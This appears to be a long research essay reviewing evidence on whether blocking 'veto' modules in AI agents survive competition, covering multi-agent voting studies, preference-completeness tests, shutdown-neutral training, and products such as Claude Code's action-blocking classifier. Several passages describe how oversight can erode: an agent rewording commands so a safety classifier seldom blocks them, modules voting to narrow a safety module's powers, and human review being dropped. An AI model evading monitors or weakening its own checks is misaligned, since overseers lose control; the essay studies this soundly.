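Under the hard veto, every design was refused by at least one module. Modules that checked proofs objected to the efficient designs, those that focused on efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs, and those that focused on simplicity objected to new mechanisms. Better judgement alone might not have prevented these refusals, because the modules disagreed about what mattered.

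Under the averaging rule, each module scored a design between 0 and 1 by filling in a questionnaire. A design that five modules scored at 0.7 and the sixth scored at 0.1 would just pass, however serious the sixth module's concern.

The modules wrote the negotiated rule after seeing the hard veto block everything. It rejects a design if some other design scores at least as well with every module and better with one. It also rejects a design that any module scores too far below its own favourite. A surviving design must win enough supporters within a fixed number of rounds, under a requirement that loosens each round. A module can still veto a design, but only by naming a specific technical fault, and the veto lasts until the module withdraws it or accepts a rebuttal.

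### What the count leaves out

The study measured success only by the number of accepted designs, which de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz say doesn't capture the quality of the decisions. All six designs had met the hard constraints, so none was an obvious mistake for a veto to block. But nobody established which designs were best, so we can't tell whether accepting six was better than accepting two.

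A rule that approves all six designs would be worse for many purposes. A bank that needs one consensus protocol gains nothing from such a rule, because it still has to choose among the six. Two approved designs are enough for the bank, but having no approved design would be a failure. Going from zero approved designs to two therefore matters much more to the bank than going from two to six, although the second step is larger by the study's measure.

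The study also ran each rule only once, on designs chosen to cause disagreement. Deadlock is unsurprising with six demanding reviewers. If each reviewer independently approved each design with probability 0.69, a unanimity rule would reject all six designs about half the time. Another run might have produced one or two acceptances under the hard veto, and the increase from two to three might not have recurred.

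A cautious developer could still learn from the experiment that there are alternatives to a hard veto and an average. Modules with a right to object did reach decisions once they had to give reasons. A test with known right answers would be needed to show whether those decisions were good enough to compete with the average.

### Unanimity among models that share a goal

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways for three agents to reach an answer after discussing a question. The agents all used the same Llama 3 model but had different expert roles. In the consensus versions, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous answer, and the discussion ended when enough agents agreed. In the voting versions, the agents discussed the question for three rounds and then chose among their answers.

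The same experiments appear in more detail in a master's thesis by the first author. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, gives identical scores for the smaller model, so the two works are one body of evidence. The thesis adds a mathematics test. The table shows its results for the smaller model (8B) and a larger one (70B). They are accuracy in percent, except for reading comprehension, which has a score that gives credit for partly correct answers:

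| Test | 8B: majority | 8B: unanimity | 70B: majority | 70B: unanimity | 70B: one agent reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.2 | 54.2 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 36.4 | 36.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 60.8 |
| Expert science (GPQA) | 32.3 | 30.0 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 43.1 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 68.0 |
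| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 59.9 | 58.8 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics (Math-lvl-5) | 9.2 | 10.8 | 23.2 | 20.7 | 26.7 |

Unanimity and majority consensus scored similarly. With the smaller model, the largest gap was 2.3 points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. These scores would give a developer little reason to remove the unanimity requirement.

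One reason is that the agents seldom disagreed for long. On the general knowledge test, all three agreed in the first round in about 60% of discussions. Agents were even more agreeable under approval voting, which let them endorse any number of answers. They endorsed so many that 59% of votes on the same test never produced a winner.

Another reason is that these agents had no status quo to keep. When one disagreed, the group kept talking until it converged or ran out of rounds. A veto-based agent would have kept its current supplier and lost the deal, but disagreement only delayed these groups. Going by the thesis's figures, unanimity took about 1.7 rounds on the general knowledge test, compared with about 1.3 for majority consensus.

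Kaesberg and colleagues also report that consensus is faster than voting, taking 1.42 rounds on average compared with 3.38. The difference comes mostly from the set-up, because the voting groups could not vote before the third round.

The last column of the table shows a greater threat to vetoes. One copy of the larger model, reasoning step by step, scored higher than the unanimous committee on all seven tests, although two of the gaps are tiny. A developer who tested only for accuracy might therefore discard the whole committee, including its veto.

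### When holding back is the right answer

The given passage doesn't answer some of the questions in the reading comprehension test, and the correct response to those is to say so. With the smaller model, voting scored higher than consensus overall, 56.7 to 43.6. But consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, and its stricter versions did best.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer can attract votes after misleading a few agents, whereas under consensus several agents in a row have to accept it. So requiring more agreement seems to help when the right choice is to hold back. Voting did better overall partly because most of the questions had answers. A test with more unanswerable questions would have favoured consensus more, just as Sah and Stiglitz's committees need stricter rules when bad projects are common.

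Some of voting's other advantage seems specific to the smaller model. Kaesberg and colleagues report that voting beats consensus by an average of 13.2 points across three reasoning tests. Two-thirds of that comes from the murder mysteries, where the smaller model had trouble following the instructions under consensus. With the larger model, the average advantage on the same three tests is 4.4 points, nearly all of it from reading comprehension.

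Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, found that the better rule depended on the model. Their groups of three agents decided whether articles of Japanese law supported a given legal claim. They compared ranked voting with a form of consensus that asked for unanimity but accepted two out of three when time ran out. Average accuracy over three yearly sets of questions was as follows:

| Model | Best single-agent method | Consensus | Voting |
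|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that capable models benefit from having to agree, because they can find and correct faults in each other's arguments. Weaker models tend to adopt the first answer offered, so they do better if they don't share their answers before the vote.

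This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only four models. Voting's lead with Qwen3 8B is about two points, or roughly two questions in each yearly set. Nearly all of voting's lead with Llama comes from a single year. Size may also be the wrong explanation, since the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, fewer than the 8B models do.

If the pattern holds for newer models, requiring agreement will become less of a handicap as models improve. That would help agents whose modules pool their judgement. It would help less if an agent's cost module and safety module have different goals, because arguing better doesn't remove the trade-off between a supplier's price and its risk. Apart from Santander's modules, the committee members in these experiments all had the same goal of finding the correct answer.

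These benchmarks also count every wrong answer equally. None of them includes a mistake that ruins the agent's owner, the kind a safety module exists to prevent.

### Waiting for the last member

A committee that needs everyone's consent also has to wait for its slowest member. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, measured how long three models took to answer in each round of a discussion. The models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and the times are in seconds:

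| Test | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.3 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 5.8 | 29.4 | 370.6 |

If the two fastest of the three models agree, a group that decides by majority can stop once the second has answered. A group that must be unanimous has to wait for the slowest, which on these figures takes about 3.5 times as long on school mathematics, 8 times as long on general knowledge and 13 times as long on competition mathematics. The difference shrinks if the two fastest models disagree, because the majority then has to wait for the third. A unanimous group can refuse sooner than it can approve, because one refusal is enough.

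The developer can't solve the problem by dropping the slowest model, because a different model can be slowest in each round. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in half of the rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

Ruan and colleagues built a system that stops the remaining models once enough models have settled on an answer. They report that it was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as earlier systems, with accuracy within 2.5%. They say that systems usually wait for every model to finish a round, even when a majority will decide. The difference in speed therefore combines time spent waiting for unneeded answers with time a veto would require, so it doesn't show that vetoes make an agent up to 20 times slower.

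A fast module can also hold the veto. The purchasing agent's safety module might be a small program that checks a supplier against a list in a few milliseconds, while the cost module reasons for a minute. Removing the veto would then save almost no time. The delay would be serious if the safety module had to reason at length about every offer and good offers expired within seconds.

Ruan and colleagues also recorded how often models changed their answers after reading other models' answers. On general knowledge, a small Llama model changed its answer in 64 of 100 cases and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer once.

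Deferring like this helps when the other model is right. But a safety module that ran on a weaker model than the rest of the agent might defer just as readily when it was right itself, and so use its veto less and less while still having it. Developers could avoid this by having the module decide before it receives the other modules' reasoning, though it would then also miss good corrections.

### Whether preferences fill in as models grow

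So far, the members' preferences have stayed fixed while the developer changed the rule for combining them. But if a single model's preferences become more complete as developers make it more capable, committee-like behaviour could disappear without anyone deciding to remove a veto.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report a trend of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, and told each model to reply only with "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and estimated how often each model would choose one state over the other.

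Larger models gave more consistent answers, and their choices contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle. A single utility function with some random variation predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average confidence in its choices as a proxy for the completeness of its preferences, and they find that this confidence rises with scale. They note that confidence alone doesn't show whether the preferences are consistent with one another.

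The measure can also be distorted by a bias towards one answer position. If a small model always answers "A", it will choose each state half the time when the options are swapped, so it will appear to have no confident preference about anything. If larger models are less prone to this bias, their measured confidence will be higher even if they have no fewer gaps than small models.

These results also compare different models rather than following one model over time. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides size, and nobody selected them for having complete preferences. But if more capable models tend to have more complete preferences, competition to build capable models would spread completeness as a by-product, much as rivals may copy a successful firm's incidental habits.

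Even then, an engineered committee of six models, each with a perfect utility function, would still leave many options unranked if all six had to consent to a change. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues describe applies to vetoes that are only an observer's way of describing a single network, and hardly at all to a separate module that can stop an action.

### How a forced choice can hide a gap

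The more basic difficulty is that a model told to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate that it doesn't rank the options. If we asked John Wentworth's first pizza committee to choose between pepperoni and mushroom, it would have to name one. If it always named pepperoni out of habit, we would record a confident preference, even though the committee would refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni if it already had mushroom.

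This case is plausible. Under Masatlioglu and Ok's rule, an agent chooses the option with the highest total when there is no status quo. Such an agent would show complete preferences in every test in *Utility Engineering*, because none of the questions gave the model a status quo. It could still block many of the trades we offered it.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use "completeness" in yet another sense. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and levels of risk, also by giving a single letter. Their completeness score is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters offered.

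A model that is equally likely to say "A" or "B" gets full marks on this score, while one that replies that it can't rank the investments loses marks, even though that answer would reveal a gap. The score is a sensible check on whether a model follows instructions, but it provides no evidence about incomplete preferences in the sense used here.

Buchanan and Foster's test of continuity would also miss a gap. They gradually improve one investment and check that the model switches from rejecting it to choosing it. An agent with a utility function passes because it switches at some point. An agent with a gap also passes, because it rejects the investment at first, has no ranking over a middle range, and finally prefers it.

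Other parts of their study are evidence against a single stable utility function. The models nearly always chose an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were consistent. But a model's strength of preference between two investments could change when the options switched places, or when there was a third option worse than both. Buchanan and Foster note that this affects the model's choices only when it is close to indifferent.

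We could explain that in two ways. The model may have a utility function and a slight bias towards one position, which determines its choice when the utilities are nearly equal. Or it may have a real gap in its preferences, so that an irrelevant feature determines its choice because nothing about the investments does. The published tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

### A test that could find one

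Researchers can tell a gap in a model's preferences from a tie by slightly improving one option. Suppose an AI model chooses investments A and B equally often, and chooses a slightly better version of A over the original A 95% of the time. If A and B are tied in utility, Buchanan and Foster's theory of choice implies that the AI model should also choose the improved A over B 95% of the time. If the AI model doesn't rank A against B, it may still choose the improved A only about half of the time.

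The researcher should then repeat the test with an improved version of B. Mazeika and colleagues' statistical method allows some options to have more variable utility than others, so it could explain the first result by treating B's utility as extremely variable. If that explanation were right, the model would choose the improved B over the original B only slightly more than half the time. If the model instead reliably prefers each improved version to its original, while still choosing evenly between A and B in every version, no utility function of this kind fits its choices.

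To find vetoes, the researcher would also have to give the model something to start with. She could tell it that it already holds A and offer to swap it for B, then tell it that it holds B and offer to swap it for A. A model that refuses both swaps, and still refuses when she adds a small bonus, behaves like a committee whose members must all consent. (It might also simply dislike change, so she would need to check that it accepts swaps that are better in every respect.)

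If she ran this test on the same model before and after further training, she could see whether the gaps were closing. The most relevant training would be for higher profit, because competition would push developers towards it.

### Free choices and changes of values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested models without forced choices. They asked questions such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it chose the one with its highest estimated utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This is far more often than chance if there are many paintings, but the estimated utilities still did not predict a substantial share of answers.

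In another test, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower when the reversed preference was strong. The researchers don't claim that current models act to prevent such changes.

This doesn't answer Thornley's worry about gaps, because a model can dislike having a preference reversed without minding having a gap filled. It might protect its preferences more firmly once the gap was filled. A useful follow-up would describe a future in which the model has come to prefer one of two options that it doesn't currently rank.

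Developers can change a model's preferences quite precisely. Buchanan and Foster found that all the models they tested were averse to risk by default, though to different degrees. When they trained an open model towards several chosen attitudes to risk, its later choices closely matched the targets. The same technique could presumably make a model more decisive if customers wanted that.

### Training an agent to leave options unranked

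Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on training in the other direction, to make an agent neutral about when it is shut down but still good at pursuing its goals. The reward, called DReST, shrinks each time the agent chooses the same option again, whether early or late shutdown.

In a simplified version, an agent plays ten rounds and chooses a short or a long round each time. Its first round of either length is worth 1, and each further round of the same length is worth 10% less than the one before. The agent earns about 6.5 in total if it always chooses long rounds and about 8.2 if it chooses each length five times. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices can come close to an even split only by choosing at random.

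The reward also measures success as a share of what the agent could have achieved in a round of that length. Adding more prizes to the long rounds therefore doesn't make them more attractive, just as a small improvement to one option shouldn't close a gap in an agent's preferences. Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents with this reward in small grid-like worlds, and the agents learned to vary the length of their rounds while still collecting prizes effectively.

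This makes it less plausible that training must remove gaps, since a developer who wants a gap can reward it. But the agents were very simple and had no competitors, and the reward protected a gap about only one thing. If a later stage of training rewarded profit alone, and long rounds earned more profit, the agent would have an incentive to choose long rounds.

### When the modules change their own rule

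Santander's modules applied the rules they were given, and also wrote one of their own and revised it. They gave up the hard veto after it blocked every design. In the revision, they adjusted settings such as how far a design could fall below a module's favourite and how much support it needed in each round. Both changes led the committee to accept more designs.

The researchers had asked the modules for a rule that would accept more designs than the hard veto, so we can't infer that committees left to themselves would become more decisive. The researchers had also forbidden any rule that reduced to one score and a threshold, which kept the modules from merging. The modules also couldn't separate and each approve its own designs. The right to object survived partly because the researchers protected it, as a company rule might.

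The revision procedure shows how such protection can be incomplete. A change to the rule needed approval from at least four of the six modules and had to pass outside checks, and the earlier rule stayed available in case something went wrong. Five modules approved the change. So although a single module could hold up a design by pointing to a technical fault, it could not hold up a change to the rule that defined its powers.

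That is a weak position for a safety module. Under the same threshold, four modules could have voted to narrow the definition of a technical fault, if the outside checks allowed it. No module in the study tried to manipulate the process, and de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did not test what would happen if one did.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026), a consultancy paper, describes a stricter way to let several parties alter a shared rule. In the paper, companies all use one published rule to decide which electronic parts are safe. Each company can add exceptions for particular parts, based on its own private test results. An exception can only make the rule reject more, and it can't affect decisions about any other part. A neutral body works out the change from the company's stated exception, so that the company can't make any other change.

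Each company has something like a veto within its own area, and the others can't weaken it by editing theirs. On artificial data with 30 test records per company, the exceptions raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.6%.

O'Hare also required each exception to pass a test of evidence before a company could propose it. In a comparison planned in advance, this requirement lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, presumably because it blocked some good exceptions along with the bad. This is a rare measurement of how much a check on changes can reduce accuracy, but it comes from a small study by a single author at his own company. The artificial data also contained few surprises, because O'Hare had built the list of permitted exceptions to include the right ones.

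## What developers build and customers choose

Unlike Santander's modules, commercial AI agents have to attract customers. Some companies that sell them have explained publicly how they arranged the parts of their products. These accounts are evidence of what developers choose, but evidence about the market has to come from customers, who decide which agents to use and how often to stop them.

### Why one agent usually makes the changes

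Cognition sells Devin, an AI agent that writes software. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) drew on the company's experience to advise developers not to split a task among several agents. Suppose one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird while another builds the bird. The background may look like Super Mario Bros. and the bird may move wrongly, and a third agent then has to combine them. Showing both agents the whole task doesn't solve the problem, because each still makes small stylistic choices that the other can't see.

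Yan considered letting agents talk until they agreed, as two human engineers would, but judged that in 2025 this would not be much more reliable than using a single agent. This is the closest his essay comes to a committee whose members must all consent. He rejected it because too much information got lost between the agents, and he did not complain that they blocked each other.

He also described two parts that developers had already merged. In 2024, many coding agents used a large model to describe a change and a small model to rewrite the file. The small model often misinterpreted descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by mid-2025 a single model more often did both jobs. Neither part had a veto, so the example shows only that developers will merge two parts when one often misinterprets the other's output.

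Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) appeared a day later and seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the research product it describes, a lead agent plans a search, starts several helpers that search at the same time, and compiles what they find. On the company's own test, Claude Opus 4 with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But multi-agent systems are more expensive to run, because they used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as ordinary chats, compared with about 4 times as many for single agents. Much of the benefit may come from the extra tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a separate test of web browsing.

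The two companies disagree less than it appears. Anthropic says that coding usually involves less work that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents are not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan did not object to helpers that only answer questions.

None of Anthropic's helper agents can block the final report. The lead agent decides whether to search further and what to use. A slow helper can delay the report, because the lead waits for each batch of helpers to finish. The product therefore has some of the delay of a unanimity rule, even though it doesn't require the helpers to agree.

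Anthropic also tried using several model judges to grade different aspects of the system's reports, but a single judge with one prompt was more consistent and closer to human judgement. This is a direct comparison between a panel and a single judge, though it concerned testing rather than the product itself.

Ten months after his first essay, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now worked, as long as only one agent made changes and the rest advised it. Devin now sends its code to a separate review agent, which finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without the coding agent's history, partly because models reason worse over very long inputs.

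The coding agent then uses what it knows about the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on, so the reviewer seems to have no veto. Yan considers this filtering key to preventing endless loops and work that the user never requested. In another of Cognition's designs, a cheaper model decides when to consult a more capable "smart friend".

Yan reports that Cognition's largest corporate customers increased their use of Devin about eightfold in six months. Neither this growth nor the general spread of multi-agent products is evidence that vetoes survive competition, because most helpers in such products act for one lead agent.

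### A veto that a developer added

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a part that can block actions. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before many actions. In *auto mode*, which Anthropic introduced as a preview in March 2026, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, Claude Code eventually asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The classifier may let some risky actions through and block some harmless ones, and it may slightly increase cost and delay.

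| Product | Part that may object | What happens when it objects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Search helper | The lead agent decides what to use |
| Devin | Review agent | The coding agent decides which findings to act on |
| Cognition's "smart friend" design | More capable model | The cheaper model decides what to do with the advice |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Classifier | The action stops, and repeated blocks lead to a request to the user |

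The agent and the classifier form a committee of two in which only the agent can propose an action, and the action goes ahead only if the classifier allows it. Customers can remove this veto by choosing a setting that skips all permission checks, which Anthropic labels dangerous.

Anthropic added this veto to a product with many rivals, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't remove every veto. However, the classifier replaced a person's slower veto.

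### Gwern's case against human approval

In 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen predicted that competition would eliminate human approval of AI actions. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which provide information and leave people to approve and carry out every action.

Gwern argued that agents would beat such tools for two reasons. Agents are better at acting, since no person has to check each step, so a business that insists on checking will tend to lose to one that doesn't. They will also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own actions can decide which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult outside sources.

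The argument about intelligence is little reason to expect safety modules to disappear. A purchasing agent could have a safety module that blocks only purchases and leaves the agent free to choose what to read and how long to think. The argument about delay is more relevant, and there is some evidence on it from Claude Code's users.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But Hyrax, a software vendor, describes a comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

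Many customers stop approving each action without being encouraged to by the vendor. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. People who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to reach 750 sessions, which would explain some of the difference. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with supervising the agent as it works.

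Users are much stricter about plans. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. If a user approves each of twenty steps with probability 0.97, independently, the whole task gets through without a refusal about 54% of the time, compared with 61% for a single check on the plan. The two kinds of check would then be similarly strict, but one interrupts the user twenty times and the other only once. (A refusal often leads to a revised step or plan, so neither figure is the share of tasks that users abandon.)

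On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. It says that among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Those who switched may already have been more productive, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

Gwern's argument about delay fits this case well, because customers and the vendor both moved away from approving each step. But an automatic veto replaced those approvals, and if the test figures are right, it blocks far more of the actions that should be blocked. The pressure Gwern described depends on how much time and attention a veto takes, so a module that answers quickly and seldom objects to harmless actions avoids most of it.

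### What happened to code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that bought AI coding tools. It provides the largest body of data on an approval step under pressure. The developers are customers of the AI vendors, so their behaviour is part of competition at the market level.

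In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. He and his colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to that of other developers in the same months, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46. The rest of the increase could have other causes, since developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

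Total volume rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing code rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Applied to a starting volume of 100 pull requests, these figures give approximately the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
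|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |

People therefore did more reviewing in total, including more with comments. But the number of changes that no person had looked at rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on the basis of AI review and automatic approval.

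The review step remained, but in a weaker form. The company's target would have encouraged this, because it counted merged changes and not the mistakes reviewers caught. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, so reviewers who looked closely delayed the merges that management was counting.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier work declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss rare disasters and gradual decay in the code, which are the main reasons to have a reviewer who can reject changes. The share of pull requests eventually merged fell from 91% to 85% even as changes received less review, though some authors may have abandoned their changes.

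This company's managers set a target and its staff adapted to it, and no rival drove the company out of the market either. Other companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some developers, by contrast, want people to remain accountable at every stage.

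### How users rate refusals

A chatbot that refuses a request resembles a veto-based agent in one respect, because the user asks for something and doesn't get it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. He used a trained classifier to label the answers in 49,938 comparisons:

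| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical concern, but the model attempts the task | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical limitation, but the model attempts the task | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Users preferred ethical refusals to normal answers only 4% of the time, compared with 13% for technical refusals. They were more forgiving when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

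The second row is the most relevant to vetoes. Answers that expressed an ethical concern but still attempted the task did about as well as normal answers. A developer who wanted to please these voters would let the safety module comment but not block. The comparison is rough, because the prompts that led to refusals differed from those that led to warnings, and the classifier was about 88% accurate.

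Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, accounted for differences between prompts by using the randomness in language models' answers. The same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes grant a nearly identical one. If chance decides which users are refused, the refusal probably caused any difference in what they do next. Kireyev applied this to logs of risky conversations and measured whether users sent another message.

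In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect, and the estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was very close to zero. GPT-3.5 users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. Users may therefore keep typing even when they are dissatisfied, or stop because they have given up only on that request. The study doesn't measure whether people cancelled or changed products.

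Other experiments suggest that the form of a refusal strongly affects how people react to it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Responses that gave general information but no actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

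A result from the same experiment is less encouraging for cautious products: participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A customer who can't easily tell that an answer is wrong will see a refusal as worse service, even if the wrong answer later does more damage. The purchasing agent's customers are in a similar position when it declines a bad supplier, because they never see the loss it prevented.

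If developers train models on ratings like these, customers' dislike of refusals also influences training, and a model could become somewhat less willing to refuse before any customer has had a chance to switch to a rival.

### Why sales and ratings are poor measures of vetoes

Refusal ratings probably overstate how much customers would dislike an internal veto. A chatbot that refuses on ethical grounds is often protecting other people from the user, while the purchasing agent's legal module protects the user from a bad contract. Most refusals also come from a single trained network, not from one part outvoting or blocking another. An internal veto needn't even produce a refusal. The agent may keep the current supplier, and its owner may never learn of the other offer. In that case she wouldn't be irritated, though she might notice after a year that a competitor's costs had fallen faster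 than hers.

Products also differ in much more than their willingness to refuse. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how refusals affect which models people choose. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones but still had larger market shares, because their answers were better. Comparing market shares alone would have suggested that refusals attract users.

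Kireyev and Vitorino's model also implies that weaker open models compete successfully for risky requests because stronger models refuse them. They expect that proprietary models could gain share if every model had to follow the same refusal policy. A decisive but otherwise inferior purchasing agent might survive in a similar way, by taking the business that cautious agents turn down.

Price differences could easily hide any effect of a veto. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from the model marketplace OpenRouter and from Microsoft Azure, finds that open models are 90% cheaper than closed models of similar intelligence. Leading models are also replaced often, and no single model is the favourite for every use. If one agent costs a tenth as much to run as another, its success is almost no evidence of whether a small loss of decisiveness matters.

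A vendor could separate these effects by giving the same agent to similar customers and switching its veto off for a random half of them. Kireyev's method might work without such an experiment if a safety module were slightly inconsistent. Researchers would look for nearly identical actions that the module sometimes blocked and sometimes allowed, and compare renewal rates between the two groups of affected customers. They would also need to record the damage from the actions that went ahead, since customers' reactions alone would not reflect most of the benefit of blocking such actions.

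### Buyers who might pay for caution

Some buyers have good reasons to want an agent that can stop itself. Anthropic treats its larger customers differently. Hyrax notes that auto mode remains optional for Claude Enterprise and for customers who use the models through the API or the big cloud providers. Anthropic may expect these customers to insist on their own controls, or it may only want to give their administrators time to prepare. Legal duties to keep an approval step could also be a reason.

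But a cautious buyer may also prefer the automatic veto to human approval. If we take Anthropic's output figure at face value, a team that keeps approving each action produces a fifth less than it would in auto mode. If we also accept the figures from the test of dangerous commands, the team is less protected too. On these numbers, cautious and hurried buyers would both choose the automatic veto and would disagree only about how readily it should block.

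Anthropic's list of companies whose teams already use auto mode by default includes Garner Health, a healthcare company, and Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, so they aren't evidence of what most companies in those industries do. But they show that customers in safety-conscious industries don't always keep approving every step. Cognition's large corporate customers, whom Yan describes as traditionally cautious, also increased their use of Devin very quickly.

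Prices would be better evidence that caution has a market value, for example if a bank paid extra for an agent with a blocking module, or an insurer charged less to insure such an agent. Public figures of this kind are hard to find. Without them, we can say that some customers get products with stricter settings, but not that they would choose a less capable agent to get a veto.

### Whether agents have removed their own vetoes

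None of these accounts describes a deployed agent that removed or weakened one of its own internal vetoes to compete. Engineers, managers or customers made each of the changes. The closest case is Devin, which sets aside some of its reviewer's findings, but Cognition designed it to do that, and the reviewer had no veto. Claude Code may repeatedly attempt an action that its classifier blocks, but this brings in the user and doesn't change the classifier's powers.

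This silence is only weak evidence that agents don't get rid of their vetoes. A vendor might not notice such behaviour, or might prefer not to publicise it. If further training taught a coding agent to word its commands so that the classifier seldom blocked them, the veto would remain in place but have little effect. The number of blocked actions would fall, just as it would if the agent were behaving better. To tell which had happened, the vendor would have to keep testing the classifier with commands it already knew to be dangerous, worded the way the current agent words them.

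## Laws and company rules that protect vetoes

Claude Code's users can turn off its classifier by changing a setting, and Anthropic could remove the classifier if the classifier was losing it customers. A law, a contract or a company policy could take these choices away. Such rules can require every competitor to have the veto, raise the cost of the mistakes that a veto prevents, or fund the veto.

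### Three ways to protect a veto

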